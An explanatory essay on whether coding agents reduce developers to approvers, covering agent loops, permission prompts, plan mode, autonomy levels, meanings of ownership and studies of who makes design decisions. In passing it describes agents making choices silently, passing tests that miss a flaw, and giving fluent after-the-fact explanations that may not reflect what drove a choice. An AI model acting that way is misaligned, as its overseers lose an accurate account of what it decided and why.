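# Do coding agents turn developers into approvers? Decisions, responsibility and the ownership of software

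## How coding agents work and where the developer is asked to decide

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in plain language, then reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to reach it. It combines a large language model, which produces text, with a surrounding program called the harness, which carries out the actions requested in that text. Well-known examples are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and GitHub Copilot's agent. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, write that such tools became mainstream with the launch of Claude Code in February 2025. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, report that 31% of developers said they used agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

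Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed code. The developer typed, a suggestion appeared in the file, and she pressed Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it, as she still can with Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. Each decision covered a small edit, usually in a file she already had open. Even so, one study of completion tools, cited in *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), found that developers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions. With agents, each decision covers a whole task instead of a few lines. *Code with Me or for Me?* compares the older assistants with agents and suggests that developers may move into a more managerial role, in which they oversee, direct and correct the agents.

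A coding agent runs on a fairly simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness takes what the developer typed, adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on permissions, and sends all of it to the model. The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or writes a message to the developer. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. If it writes a message, the turn ends and control returns to the developer. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The loop doesn't require a person to act between the instruction and the closing message, so every other point at which a developer acts is there because the toolmaker built it in or the developer turned it on.

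Other agents work in much the same way. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that seven rely mainly on a simple loop of thinking, acting and observing the result. The rest range from fixed pipelines to elaborate searches over many candidate solutions. Every agent studied that lets the model act for itself gives it tools to read, search, edit and run code.

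### One request, from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer wants users to be able to sign in to her working website, so she types "add a login page". This instruction is her first chance to give input and the least restricted, since she can write as much or as little as she likes. Her four words leave nearly everything open, including whether users sign in with a password or an emailed link, how long they stay signed in, and what happens after ten wrong guesses.

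Some of the answers may already be in a standing instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and can also read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use too. Anthropic recommends filling the file with build commands, coding standards, architectural decisions and anything else the developer would otherwise have to explain again. A line such as "all sign-ins go through the existing account service" would settle much about the login page. But the file gives the developer only weak control, because the model treats it as context, nothing enforces it, and the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions. The agent can also draft the file from what it finds in the code, so the standing instructions may themselves be something the agent proposed to the developer.

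The agent then searches the project for existing pages, the user records and the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises developers to give context and direction, and says they need not specify which files to read or which commands to run.

If the request allows several reasonable approaches, the agent may ask the developer which to take. Claude writes both the questions and their multiple-choice answers, asking one to four questions at a time with two to four options each, according to Anthropic's guidance for programmers who build on the agent. For the login page, the options might be a password, an emailed link or sign-in through Google. An application can also let the developer type her own answer.

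The agent may next write a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, which the developer switches on with a keystroke or sets as a project's default, the agent explores the project and writes out the changes it proposes. It normally cannot edit the source files until she approves. According to Anthropic, she can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it and check each edit, or refuse and describe what to change. She can also edit the plan herself in a text editor.

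The agent then creates the form, installs a package that scrambles passwords before storing them, and adds a column to the user database. Before some of these steps it may stop with a permission prompt, a request to take one action. Tools differ in which actions need permission. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Codex, under the standard preset in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, edits and runs commands freely inside the project folder but asks before it writes elsewhere or goes online. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and sessions now normally start with a second model checking actions in the developer's place.

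A permission prompt is about an action, and judging an action is different from reading code. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished program. A developer could read every line of the login page and not learn that the agent had opened a file of passwords while writing it.

The developer can also interrupt the agent without being asked. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the agent at once, while a typed correction reaches the model after the running tool calls finish and before its next step. She can undo the agent's file edits by rewinding, because the harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it. Rewinding restores only files, so it does not reverse changes the agent has already made to a live database.

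Before handing the work back, the agent runs the project's tests, reads any failures, edits and tries again. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* walks through a similar small job, adding a like button, and explains that the agent in this kind of loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context. Passing tests are evidence only about what they cover. If no test tries an eleventh wrong password, the agent can pass every test and still hand back a page that accepts unlimited guesses.

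The developer gets back a set of changed lines, called a diff. She can read it on her own machine, and on a team she will often put it into a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. In code review, her colleagues then read the diff, comment on particular lines and ask for changes, while automated checks run. Merging the pull request makes the login page part of the shared code.

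Some agents open the pull request themselves. GitHub's Copilot agent does this and then requests the developer's review. If the project requires approvals, however, hers does not count, and another reviewer has to approve the work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. She is therefore in much the same position as if she had written the code. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an approval from Copilot's own review feature count toward the requirement. This option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

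In real sessions, developers return to earlier steps more often than this account suggests. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The study started from Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. It identified seven stages in the developers' supervision: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable, such as an instruction file). These developers generally taught the agent after reviewing some of its output, whereas Sheridan's supervisor teaches the machine before the run.

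Real sessions can also be much shorter. Claude Code's automatic mode nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, and plan mode is optional. A developer who leaves the settings as they are might type a four-word prompt and do nothing more until the diff arrives.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, provide terms for these differences. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They treat it as a choice separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every step. They name their five levels after the role left to the user.

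| Role | What the user does | Where it appears in the login task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Writing the form by hand and asking for a single function |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit the plan or take over | Rewriting the plan in a text editor; stopping the agent to write the password check herself |
| Consultant | Gives preferences, feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes | Choosing between a password and an emailed link; sending the plan back with a comment; requesting changes on the pull request |
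| Approver | Responds when the agent meets a blocker or a consequential action | Allowing the database change; supplying a key for the email service; merging |
| Observer | Watches, with an emergency stop as the only control | Letting the agent run unprompted and reading its log |

The five roles fit coding work only loosely, because Feng and colleagues assign a level to an agent's design as a whole, while a developer building one login page can move through three or four roles in an afternoon. Writing the instruction doesn't belong to any one level, since whoever issues the request counts as the user at every level. Strict observers are also rare, because Claude Code users can interrupt the agent with new directions, not only switch it off. When Wu and colleagues piloted their survey, participants found the five roles hard and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain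 scale running from close supervision to independent work.

Feng and colleagues place plan approval lower on the scale of autonomy than the approver role, despite the name. Their approver sees the plan only for transparency, and the agent does not seek feedback on it. A user who can comment on the plan and have the agent redo it is a consultant, and one who can edit it directly is a collaborator. These roles depend on what the design permits, so a developer who can comment on plans but reads each one for three seconds and presses yes is still a consultant. In the ordinary sense, though, she is an approver, because she only accepts or rejects what the agent proposes and has not framed the alternatives. Arguments about what agents do to developers concern this broader sense.

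### Four meanings of ownership

People who worry about those arguments often say that developers are losing ownership of their code. "Ownership" can mean at least four things, and a developer can easily have some of them without the others.

Ownership can mean the feeling that a piece of code is one's own, which researchers call psychological ownership. It can also mean being answerable for the code. If the login page locks out every customer, somebody has to explain the failure, repair it and bear the consequences. Ownership can also mean understanding the code well enough to fix or extend it later. Finally, it can mean legal title, which is the right to license the code, sell it or stop others from copying it.

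These could already separate before AI. A freelancer may sign over the rights to a login page and still feel that it is hers. An engineer who inherits a departed colleague's code is responsible for it from the first day, perhaps months before she understands it. Agents make such separations more likely, because a developer can now merge a page that she is responsible for without having written it or, possibly, read it.

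Evidence about one meaning of ownership therefore says little about the others. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four prominent early adopters from 2025, then surveyed a broader group of practitioners in 2026. Humans were firmly accountable in the first group and fundamentally remained so in the second, even as agents took on much more of the work. The study is exploratory, and they claim no statistical generalisation. Taken at face value, its findings concern who answers for the software. A developer can accept full responsibility for a login page that doesn't feel like hers and that she couldn't repair without the agent.

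It is unclear who designed the login page. The developer typed four words, may have picked an option from a list the model wrote or skimmed a plan, and merged the result. She could be said to have made the decisions that mattered and left the typing to a machine, or to have approved a design without seeing the alternatives. Which description is right depends on what counts as a design choice, what the agent would have built if she had said nothing, and whether she used any judgement in approving the result. The answer also affects what she can fairly be said to own when the page fails.

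## The view that developers have become approvers

People who think that developers have become approvers would say that the agent designed the login page, because agreeing to a design is not the same as making one.

Marek Zaremba-Pike, Photoroom's head of backend, makes this case in *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent*. He begins with an engineer who changed their Slack job title to Senior Claude Reviewer, a joke he finds uncomfortably accurate. He argues that by the time a pull request exists, it has already been decided where the feature should live, how far to stretch an existing abstraction and whether the system should take on one more special case. The engineer can still reject the work, but he considers this "damage control" rather than design.

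### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A short instruction leaves most choices about the software open.
2. The agent fills the gaps, usually without mentioning that it has done so.
3. The choices reach the developer together, inside a result that already works.
4. Accepting that result takes less effort than any other response.
5. So the developer weighs only what the agent put forward, and often doesn't know there was a choice.

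Instructions by their nature leave gaps that something has to fill to produce a program. Only evidence can show whether agents fill those gaps silently, whether developers accept the result, and whether they know what they have accepted.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius. The request doesn't cover negative radii. One programmer might make the function report an error, while another might let it return a negative volume. Mitsui points out that a requirement settling every such question would be the program itself.

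It is less clear how much developers leave open in practice, because they can add to an instruction later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified tasks upfront and refined their requests as they went. So the first request does leave gaps, but the developer gets several chances to fill them. She might see the first version of the login page and only then say that she wanted sign-in through Google.

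The agent could also ask the developer what she wants. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, though many of the prompts were requests to explain code or run routine version-control commands, which may leave little to clarify.

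Running the same request again may not reveal the choice either. Mitsui cites Richter and Papadakis, who found that a model given an underspecified request tends to interpret it the same way each time. A developer who generated the login page three times and got thirty-day sessions each time could easily conclude that this is how login pages work.

The bundling in the third step happens because an agent's basic loop doesn't need a person between the instruction and the finished work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that agents can turn a half-formed requirement into a large amount of plausible code, which makes one interpretation concrete before the developer has decided what she wants. *CONTRA* (2026) points out that later work may then build on that interpretation, making it harder to correct.

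A working result also makes it harder to separate the decisions in the bundle. In vibe coding, people build software by conversation and largely stop reading the code. They accept a result by watching it run rather than checking it against a design, according to *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). If the developer watches her login page run, she learns that she can sign in, but not how the page stores passwords.

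Lalit Maganti describes going through this in *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, his 2026 account of building a set of tools for the SQLite database. For most of January he delegated almost all the design and all the implementation to Claude, and got a working parser, a formatter and a web playground. When he reviewed the code in detail at the end of the month, he found it tangled and did not understand large parts of it.

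*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional programmer, Nikos, to illustrate why someone might approve an agent's plan without examining each decision in it. Nikos is building a website for reviewing conference papers and asks an agent to control who can see what. The agent's plan hides the reviewers' names from the authors but doesn't hide the authors' names from the reviewers. Nikos would have wanted both, but the choice takes up one line of a long plan, and approving everything is less work than checking each decision, so he approves the plan without noticing that there was a choice to make. The paper invents this story to motivate Aporia, a tool that presents such choices to the programmer as questions, so the story explains the argument but isn't evidence for it.

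Accepting changes is easy and can also become a habit. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) reports that when Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, he described a workflow in which the developer never opens a diff and mostly presses "Accept All". He meant it for throwaway prototypes. Developers on a team also face social pressure. Zaremba-Pike writes in the Photoroom essay that once an implementation exists, rejecting it feels like slowing everyone down.

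This step fits real sessions less well. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, and pushback was about as common when the agent wrote nearly all the code. These early adopters may be more demanding than most users, but they did not press "Accept All" every time.

Defenders of the view can reply that people push back on what they notice, such as a failing test or a button in the wrong place. Correcting the button does not change a session length that the developer never thought about. This reply seems fair, but it makes the argument depend heavily on whether developers notice the choices.

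Mitsui has the most direct evidence on this, although it concerns tests and automated reviews, not people. He built 40 small programming tasks, each with one point deliberately left unspecified and two reference programs that differed on that point. He had three models write 600 test suites from the same requirements. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished the two programs, so a developer who saw every test pass would not learn which option the code implemented.

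Asking a model to review the finished work critically helped little, since only 4 of 30 reviews named the point Mitsui had deliberately left open. When he asked for a review of the requirement instead, all 30 reviews found it, but they listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned that one. Listing open questions is therefore easier than knowing which ones deserve attention. The tasks were single functions, and an experienced programmer might well have thought of negative radii unprompted.

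This view doesn't assume that developers are careless. Some do accept work they haven't fully followed, like the participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) who understood the expected output but not all of the implementation. But even a developer who reads a plan carefully sees mainly the option the agent picked. A practitioner interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) described a plan that relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, so she could have read the plan carefully without finding the problem.

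### Five ways an agent shapes the architecture

In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of argument about a larger matter than negative radii, the architecture of a system. Architecture is a system's large-scale structure: its parts, the technologies they use and how they connect. The researchers surveyed six tools and identified five mechanisms by which agents make architectural choices. They say almost no one reviews these choices as architectural ones.

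One mechanism is model selection, because different models write structurally different code. Konrad and colleagues cite the code-analysis company SonarSource, which found that each model has a distinct "coding personality". If a developer switches models, the same four-word prompt may therefore produce a differently built login page. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of respondents matched the model to the difficulty of the task, while 27% usually kept the tool's default. But a developer can choose a stronger model for a difficult task without knowing how it will structure her code.

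Task decomposition is the way an agent splits up its work. Claude Code can hand individual files to helper agents called subagents, and Cursor can run several agents in parallel copies of a project. If one subagent writes the login form and another writes the user records, the division between their tasks may become a boundary between two modules of the program. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Delegation probably creates module boundaries in at most that share of sessions, since a subagent that only searches the code doesn't create one.

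An agent's defaults matter when the developer has set no rules. Instruction files and automatic checks can constrain an agent, but somebody has to write them, and Konrad and colleagues expect an agent without them to fall back on patterns from its training data. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) removed the existing examples of a certain kind of code from a project and asked agents to write a new one. All four models returned record IDs as numbers, although text would also have worked, so other programs that read those IDs have to expect numbers. Many projects probably have similar gaps. Rombaut cites an analysis of 2,926 repositories which found that developers configure their agents in fragmented ways and rarely use advanced features.

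When developers use scaffolding, someone else has already made the technical choices. A template for a new project includes a framework, a database, a sign-in system and a way to put the software online. Konrad and colleagues note that Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which build web applications from a description, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. An autonomous agent can go further and produce a whole project from one prompt. Someone who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a sign-in method and a deployment, with no explanation of why they were chosen.

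The last mechanism is the integration protocol, the standard by which a program connects to outside services. Some tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and so do the systems they produce. Older tools write the connection to each service directly into the code, which ties the system to the platform that generated it. Konrad and colleagues argue that in both cases the tool, rather than the team, determines how the system connects. This mechanism seems narrower than the others, since it matters a great deal for a chatbot that looks up customer records but hardly at all for a plain login page.

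Human architects also make choices that nobody reviews, but Konrad and colleagues think three properties set the agents' choices apart. *Scale* means that the agent chooses the framework, database, sign-in and deployment together in a single interaction. *Speed* means that the agent settles in seconds what a team might discuss for days. *Opacity* means that the choices sit in the generated code without a design document or a decision record, which is a short note of what a team chose and why.

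Scale and speed are hard to dispute for anyone who has watched an agent build a project. Opacity is more doubtful, partly because people are not very transparent either. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) compared 204 data analyses by AI with 19 by humans and checked how many of the decisions in the code also appeared in the written report. The AI reports mentioned about 64% of them and the human reports about 53%. Data analysis differs from building software, and 19 is a small sample, but the result does not support the idea that humans document their choices better.

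Teams can also record agents' work. The developers in the SWE-chat data used a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting code. But such a log only preserves the conversation, so a reader may have to search hundreds of tool calls to find out why the agent chose one database over another. Without a log, the reasoning can disappear when the session ends, as Felder and colleagues heard from practitioners. So opacity, unlike the scale and speed of an agent's work, seems to depend on how a team sets up its tools.

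None of this establishes that the agents choose badly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam, who found that the number of architectural smells (structures that often signal a design problem) did not change after Java projects adopted agents. The review also cites work in which the structure of agents' code eroded faster than that of human code over long tasks. But the view concerns who made the choices, and a developer can approve good designs as easily as bad ones.

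### Three prompts for a chatbot

Konrad and colleagues illustrate their argument by having Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, with default settings and nothing carried over between attempts. All three chatbots ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini, and only the prompts differed.

| What the prompt asked for | What the program contained | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
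| Answer product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | A loader for the list and a chat handler | 141 | 2 |
| Return structured data giving the customer's intent, a confidence level and the things mentioned, and validate its format | A format checker, a retry handler and a fallback reply | 472 | 4 |
| Act as an agent that can search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass the customer to a human | A tool registry, a loop for running tools and an SQLite database | 827 | 6 |

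The largest program is nearly six times as long as the smallest. Konrad and colleagues describe the task as the same for all three and conclude that prompt wording alone produced structurally different systems.

This conclusion is too strong, because the prompts asked for different functions. A chatbot that can look up an account and transfer the customer to a person does more than one that gives answers from a list. A human programmer would also have needed more code to build it, so we can learn little about the coding agent from the difference in code size.

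The demonstration does show that a short request can require a lot of hidden infrastructure. Konrad and colleagues divide this infrastructure into two kinds. Some is *fundamental*, such as the code that runs a chatbot's tools and returns the results, which is needed however good the model is. The rest is *contingent*. For example, the second program checks the model's output and retries when the format is wrong, and that code may shrink as models get better at producing the right format.

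This distinction complicates the claim that developers are approvers. Where the infrastructure is fundamental, the agent had little to decide, because a request for tools is already a request for something to run them. The developer made that choice in the prompt, though she may not have realised how much she was asking for. Konrad and colleagues therefore suggest that teams review prompts as architectural documents and note what each request would add before the agent generates any code.

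The parts that nobody requested are better evidence of the agent's own choices. None of the three prompts, as the paper quotes them, names a web framework, but all three programs use Express. The third prompt doesn't mention a database either, but the agent added SQLite. The agent used Express even when the prompt changed, so that choice looks more like default configuration than wording shaping a design.

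Three programs are too few to establish even that. Konrad and colleagues ran each prompt once, with one agent, and describe the exercise as "illustration, not experimental proof". They propose repeating it with prompts that prescribe as little as possible, to find out what the agent decides by itself. To test whether wording matters, someone would need to describe the same functions in several differently worded prompts and run each prompt many times. Wording would matter if programs from different prompts differed more than programs from the same prompt.

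### Developers have always inherited choices

One objection is that developers never designed everything in their software. Someone who builds a login page with the web framework Django inherits its method of storing passwords and its two-week sessions without choosing either. A new employee inherits an architecture from senior colleagues, some of whom have left. Senior developers have also long approved work they didn't write. *15+ years of working with coding agents*, a post by the founder of the database company RavenDB, compares reviewing an agent's output to mentoring junior engineers, and describes the shift to agents as the same one that happened earlier with the author's team.

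The usual reply is that those choices came with authors, documents and reasons. A developer who wonders about Django's two-week sessions can learn from its documentation how to change them, and can read years of public discussion among its maintainers. She can ask a senior colleague why the user records are split across two databases. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Ozkaya, argues that architecture decisions encode why a system has its structure, as well as what code exists. If the two databases exist because of a privacy rule, the next developer needs to know that before she merges them.

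When an agent splits the records, the only reason may be that similar projects in its training data did so. If the developer asks why, the agent will give a fluent explanation, but it may have composed that explanation afterward, and the explanation may not describe what led to the choice.

The reply is a good one, but it overstates how well teams kept track of the reasons behind their software in the past. Osmani (2026) writes in *The Intent Debt* that a system's goals and rationale are likely to be incomplete and scattered across documents and discussions, if a team has them at all. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". They also recall that tools for recording design reasons often failed in practice, because one person did the work of writing the reasons down and someone else benefited later. Agents reduce this work, since they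 can draft the reasons for a person to check. The plans in *Waypoint* list the alternatives that the agent rejected, which few developers recorded before leaving a team.

A written reason doesn't help much if no one on the team has absorbed it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, uses the term cognitive debt for the understanding that a team loses when it builds too fast. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, she warns that people may not know how their own intentions were implemented, even where the code would be easy to understand. *Cognitive debt* (Storey, 2026) adds that the problem appears as "a silent loss of shared theory" and doesn't usually show up as failing builds. Teams without agents can also lose their understanding, but usually at least one person had to understand the code to write it.

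The reply also fits some mechanisms better than others. People wrote the templates and the integration protocols, and a developer can read about both, so inheriting them through an agent is much like inheriting Django. An agent differs most from a framework when it fills a gap during the task. A developer who picks Django can learn its conventions once and rely on them for years. She may not know that her agent picked thirty-day sessions, and a different model might pick something else next month.

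The objection refutes the claim that inheriting a design is new, but it doesn't address the claim that developers now inherit choices without knowing it. That second claim has the least direct evidence about people of any part of the argument. Developers could also avoid the problem. Zaremba-Pike expects agents to get better at system design, and he is happy for them to draft designs and argue with plans. At Photoroom, he proposes that engineers shape the request and the technical approach before the agent starts, at least for meaningful changes to important systems.

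Maganti eventually did something similar. According to Willison, he threw away the January version and started again after finding that easy refactoring had tempted him to put off key design decisions. The second version took much longer, with far more of the decisions made by a human, and the resulting library was robust enough to last.

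## The view that developers still make the decisions that matter

A developer who makes the key design decisions and then delegates the code, as Maganti did the second time, is hard to call an approver. Some people think that most work with agents already looks like this. In their view, the developer designed the login page. She decided that the site should have accounts, chose an emailed link over a password, and tried the page before merging it, while the agent chose the function names.

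Defenders of this view point out that some decisions about software matter much more than others. The important ones are what to build, which approach to take and what counts as done. If a site doesn't need accounts, good code won't make its login page useful. If passwords are the wrong approach for the site's customers, the page will be a mistake even if the agent implements them perfectly. Somebody also has to decide whether a page that accepts unlimited guesses is finished. They hold that people make these decisions and hand over the rest, as architects, managers and users of compilers have long done. An architect, for example, designs a house without choosing where each screw goes.

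This argument works only if developers really keep these decisions and the ones they hand over matter less. Researchers have far more evidence about who makes each decision than about how much it matters.

### Who decides in Claude Code sessions

The largest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a language model to list all the meaningful decisions in each transcript. The model sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which language to use, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions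 for each session.

Suppose the developer asks for an emailed link and adds that it must expire after fifteen minutes. She has presumably made two planning decisions. If Claude then writes the page in TypeScript and puts the form in a separate file, it has made two execution decisions.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This oversimplifies the results, since Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, and these can include the choice of approach. The percentages also give every decision the same weight, so the developer could make seven of the ten planning decisions about her login page even if one of Claude's three let strangers into her customers' accounts.

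Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took between prompts, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

But a long run of actions doesn't always mean the user has given up control. The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. By this standard, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must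 enforce and notices when it gets one wrong.

A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap seems to come from experts doing different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with about 9% more actions, which compounds to roughly 40% between novice and expert. Still, an agent can evidently work for a long time either because the user left the planning to it or gave it a good plan.

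Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified it as achieving the user's aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved set of changes) or the user's own confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28 to 33%. The difference was proportionally larger in sessions that ran into trouble, where 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

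Defenders can fairly argue that these users contribute something the agent lacks, since their knowledge would be unlikely to double the success rate if they simply approved every proposal. The findings show that the user matters, but not whether she designs or approves, because a knowledgeable approver would also do better by rejecting more bad proposals. The model also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

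The study has other limits. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifications are hard to validate, because the transcripts can be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity in which people presumably make fewer decisions once the agent is running. It also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. Only about 56% of the sessions consisted mainly of writing, fixing or testing code or orchestrating agents, so the 70% figure also describes people who were analysing data or writing documents. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people stay in charge.

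The biggest problem for the dispute about approvers is that the model may not have listed every decision. Suppose neither the developer nor Claude mentions how long users stay signed in. The code still sets a time limit, but a model that reads the transcript may not recognise it as a decision. People who call developers approvers worry about these unstated choices, and Anthropic's percentages may leave many of them out.

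### What experienced developers keep for themselves

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025 and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. Two of the 13 were only debugging. The other 11 all controlled the design of what they were building: eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan a person had written.

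One participant was building a login system for a data-labelling platform, which was outside their own field. They had the agent draft a 70-step plan, then reviewed it to make sure they could test each part. They never let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time, and they rejected packages that it tried to install. They checked the result by using the interface, without reading the diffs. Someone who thinks developers have become approvers could point out that the agent wrote the plan and all the code. But the participant also amended, divided and tested the work throughout, which a defender of the opposite view could cite as evidence that they did far more than approve it.

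Participants who knew their field kept even more control. Nine of the 13 worked in areas they knew and reviewed every change the agent made. Across the whole group, the median participant gave the agent 1.8 steps per prompt.

Huang and colleagues didn't ask about control in their survey, but 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned that they drove the requirements and the architecture. None thought that agents could replace human decision-making. They disagreed more about whether agents were suitable for high-level plans, with 13 responses in favour and 23 against. Some of those in favour wanted an agent to argue with, and one had asked it to challenge a proposal.

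These developers may have been more careful than usual because two researchers were watching them, and the survey had a response rate of only 6%. The study also describes how developers worked in 2025, and Huang and colleagues accept that newer agents may need less line-by-line review, but they expect production software to still need human supervision. Anthropic's own research, cited in its report on trends for 2026, similarly found that developers used AI in roughly 60% of their work but felt able to "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their tasks.

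Developers can also stop reading most of the code and still keep the larger decisions. Ververs and colleagues analysed the writings of four early adopters: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. All four established the purpose, constraints and criteria for success before delegating anything, and kept decisions about architecture and technology for themselves. They differed sharply in how they handled the code. Ronacher reviewed every line, and Hashimoto removed even working fixes if he didn't understand them. Steinberger wrote that he no longer read most of the code, though he knew what the components were and how they fitted together.

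Steinberger is probably the defenders' best example, because he gave up the part of the work that they consider less important and kept the rest. He thinks the important decisions now are about the programming language and the dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. (His choice of language would count as execution in Anthropic's study.) But he doesn't always decide what he wants before delegating. When he works on a user interface, he often makes a deliberately vague request, watches the page change in his browser, and builds on what he likes, which sometimes includes something he hadn't thought of. He is then selecting from what the agent proposes, as an approver would, although he does so over many rounds and with strong opinions about what he wants.

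Four well-known engineers who write about their methods are unlikely to be typical, so Ververs and colleagues also surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about who should do each of 19 tasks. The table shows some answers from the 171 respondents who used agents.

| Task | Only or mainly the human | Both about equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
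| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

The answers support the defenders on who decides what to build and when it is done, since large majorities want a person to set the goal and accept the result. They give weaker support on who chooses the approach. None of the 19 tasks was choosing an architecture, and only a small majority assigned the closest task, developing and criticising ideas in a plan, mainly to the human. The early adopters had also split up the work themselves, whereas the 2026 respondents slightly preferred to have the agent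 do it.

The survey question was who *should* do each task. A developer who merges every pull request after a glance can sincerely answer that the decision to ship should be hers. So the survey is good evidence that developers want to keep these decisions, but weaker evidence that they make them with any care.

### Agents compared with compilers

Defenders also argue that handing over details is not new. A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run, and hardly any programmers now write those instructions by hand. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, Grady Booch, who co-created a standard notation for software designs, compares AI coding tools to early compilers, which also made programmers fear for their jobs. "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not," he tells developers.

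Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, made the comparison more bluntly at a conference in May 2026. According to Savio's *Torvalds on AI*, he said it made him angry when people boasted that AI had written 99% of their code, because compilers had already written 100% of it. He still thinks programmers need to understand the system underneath. TechRadar's *'AI is a great tool, but it's a tool'* reports that he also warned against relying too heavily on AI tools, especially where security is concerned.

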